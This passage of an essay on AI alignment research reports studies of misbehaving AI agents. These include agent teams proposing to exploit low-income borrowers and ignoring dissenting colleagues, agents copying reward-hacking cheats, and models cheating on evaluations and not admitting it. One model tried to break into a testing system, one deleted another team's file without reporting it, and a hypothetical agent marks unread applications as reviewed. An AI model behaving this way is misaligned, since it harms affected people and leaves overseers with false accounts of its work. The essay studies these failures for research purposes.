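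With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents served the client better than single agents did but followed the ethical standard less closely. In one task, a bank wanted to increase profits from borrowers who often extended their loans or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. A single agent refused to target these people and proposed fairer products, which scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting postal codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators, which scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

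Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers excluded refusals, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also favored the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the language model's (a correlation of 0.57).

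The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent divided a task, requirements that it didn't write into the smaller tasks tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that made financial projections or searched the web did not. Second, agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents ignored colleagues that objected, then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent approved a plan to maximize misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

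The gap depends heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated how much a team's score differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
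| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in two settings but did not change in the third. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. The paper's earlier title stated that AI organizations "are" more effective but less aligned, and the revised title says "can be". Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

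Several ideas from research on human organizations bear on these results. One is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less when they think someone else will act. Suppose an agent working alone notices 90 percent of the unfair criteria in a hiring plan. If three agents share the work and each assumes that the others are checking, each might notice only 40 percent. The chance that at least one of them notices a given criterion is

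1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Three reviewers would then do worse than one, even if the team always listened to objections. Grote and colleagues' theory of accountability also fits, because the agents that recognized a problem lacked the control to stop the proposal.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues knew of some of this research. They mention diffusion of responsibility in a footnote, and two of their 59 references are reviews of why organizations fail. Their experiment shows that some teams are less aligned than their members. They tried 90 versions of the consultancy, which varied in hierarchy, size, roles and communication, but the structure made little difference, and simple reviews did not close the gap either. Organization researchers could plausibly have told developers where to look for such failures, but nobody has shown that they could fix them.

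Other experiments also found that groups of agents behave differently from single ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, depending on group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied conformity, a long-standing subject of social psychology, in AI agents.

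*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents copy a teammate that cheats to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents shown an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those shown an empty record. Managers normally expect that rejecting bad work will teach others not to repeat it, but with these agents they might also need to hide the rejected work.

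### Systems that people trust

IS and management scholars, by contrast, risk calling a system aligned while it games its task if they take alignment to mean only that people trust the system or that it suits their organization. Machine-learning researchers call such gaming reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the hiring company asks an AI agent to review 500 applications by Friday, and the agent reads 300 and marks the rest as reviewed. The recruiters receive their list on time and in the right format, and may trust the agent more as a result.

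Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. These are some of Gray Swan's results:

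| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. The gap between the best and worst models is still too large to ignore. Over 200 similar tasks, a company could expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat once or twice and Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat about 126 times. Even Astra would have about an 80 percent chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). The real numbers could be lower, because everyday work may offer fewer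 opportunities to cheat than these scenarios.

Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action outside the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behavior tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not consistently admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one task that was impossible because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system.

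Users' complaints show a different pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Only 217 (6 percent) concern reward hacking, while 1,566 concern overeager agents that did more than their users wanted. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them. People can report only what they notice, so complaints will miss the most successful cheating, as would a survey of users' trust.

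The tests show that people can't rely on a model's own account of its work. This plausibly hurts IS and management, but no study has compared companies that measured only trust or fit with companies that also tested for cheating. Some IS research already avoids the problem. Kaltenpoth and Müller advise companies to test models before adoption and monitor them afterwards. Saffarizadeh and colleagues set out to study trust, not to certify that a system deserves it.

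A system with a low cheating rate can still have other faults. The hiring model that copies past recruiters doesn't cheat, because it does exactly what its developers asked. A test for cheating also wouldn't reveal that a program doesn't work with a hospital's records. Value sensitive design or an IS study of the organization would be more likely to catch these faults.

### A concept from economics at work

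Travis LaCroix had earlier written with Yoshua Bengio about what economics could learn from AI. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* instead applies economics to AI. The paper adds a third source of misalignment to misspecified objectives and unequal information: a system may serve some principals at the expense of others, as when the hiring model helps managers but treats applicants unfairly. LaCroix calls these the objectives, information and principals axes.

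Improving one axis can make another worse. If the company gives applicants a say, their demands may conflict with the managers', which makes the objective harder to specify. Problems can also reinforce each other. Software that predicts crime from arrest records sends more police to areas they already patrol heavily. The police then make more arrests there, which seem to confirm the prediction, and the residents have the least power to correct the prediction.

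One benefit of the framework is that anyone who calls a system "aligned" has to specify with whom and how closely. LaCroix also uses it to predict that alignment becomes harder as a system becomes more general, enters more settings and affects more kinds of people. Suppose 100 policies are possible and each principal independently accepts half of them. Three principals would agree on about 12 policies, and seven would agree on fewer than one. In practice people's preferences overlap more than this, but the example shows why a system that predicts protein shapes, with a precise goal and few direct stakeholders, is easier to align than a general chatbot.

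The framework changes when applied to AI systems, since LaCroix accepts that they, unlike employees, have no inherent values. The paper treats inner alignment (whether a system adopts its specified objective) mainly as an information problem. This is debatable, because learning that a model has acquired the wrong goal doesn't correct the goal.

The borrowing has therefore produced a clearer diagnosis but no new training method. LaCroix presents the framework as a complement to technical work and points out that machine-learning researchers already use economic ideas to train and oversee systems. The claim that better governance follows from the diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

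### The case for a division of labor

Much of the separation may be specialization. A researcher can study why nurses stop using a program without knowing how reward models work, or train reward models without studying hospital routines. Low rates of co-authorship, like those between AI safety and AI ethics, would then be no more worrying than low rates between surgeons and hospital accountants. The experiment on AI teams offers some support for this view, because switching from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in two of three settings, apparently without any help from organization theory.

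But a division of labor works only if someone puts the parts together. In the news recommendation task, a developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed the extra misinformation that teams recommended. A company that checked whether the team served its business would have been pleased with the number of views. To find the problem, someone had to test the whole team against a standard other than business success.

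Separate vocabularies can also prevent mistakes. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from harmful outcomes alone. If people call every bad result unintended, misalignment becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. A system can be well aligned and cause harm by accident, or be misaligned and cause none. This is a reason for IS scholars to keep a separate name for organizational fit, and for management scholars to treat accountability as a separate condition.

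Some critics may avoid technical work because they reject its framing. A better training method doesn't settle whether a city should have armed police robots at all, and studying one may suggest that the decision has already been made. Such a critic loses little by ignoring the technical literature, but loses more when claiming that a method can't work. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, for example, weakened their criticism of RLHF by asserting that language models can't reason.

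Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses the technical research to reject the framing. The paper cites proofs that no general procedure can verify alignment for every sufficiently complex system, but acknowledges that these proofs concern the worst case and don't rule out guarantees in narrower cases. It also cites the experiment on AI teams as evidence that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups. Großmann wants technical alignment to continue alongside political and institutional measures, and LaCroix draws a similar conclusion from economics.
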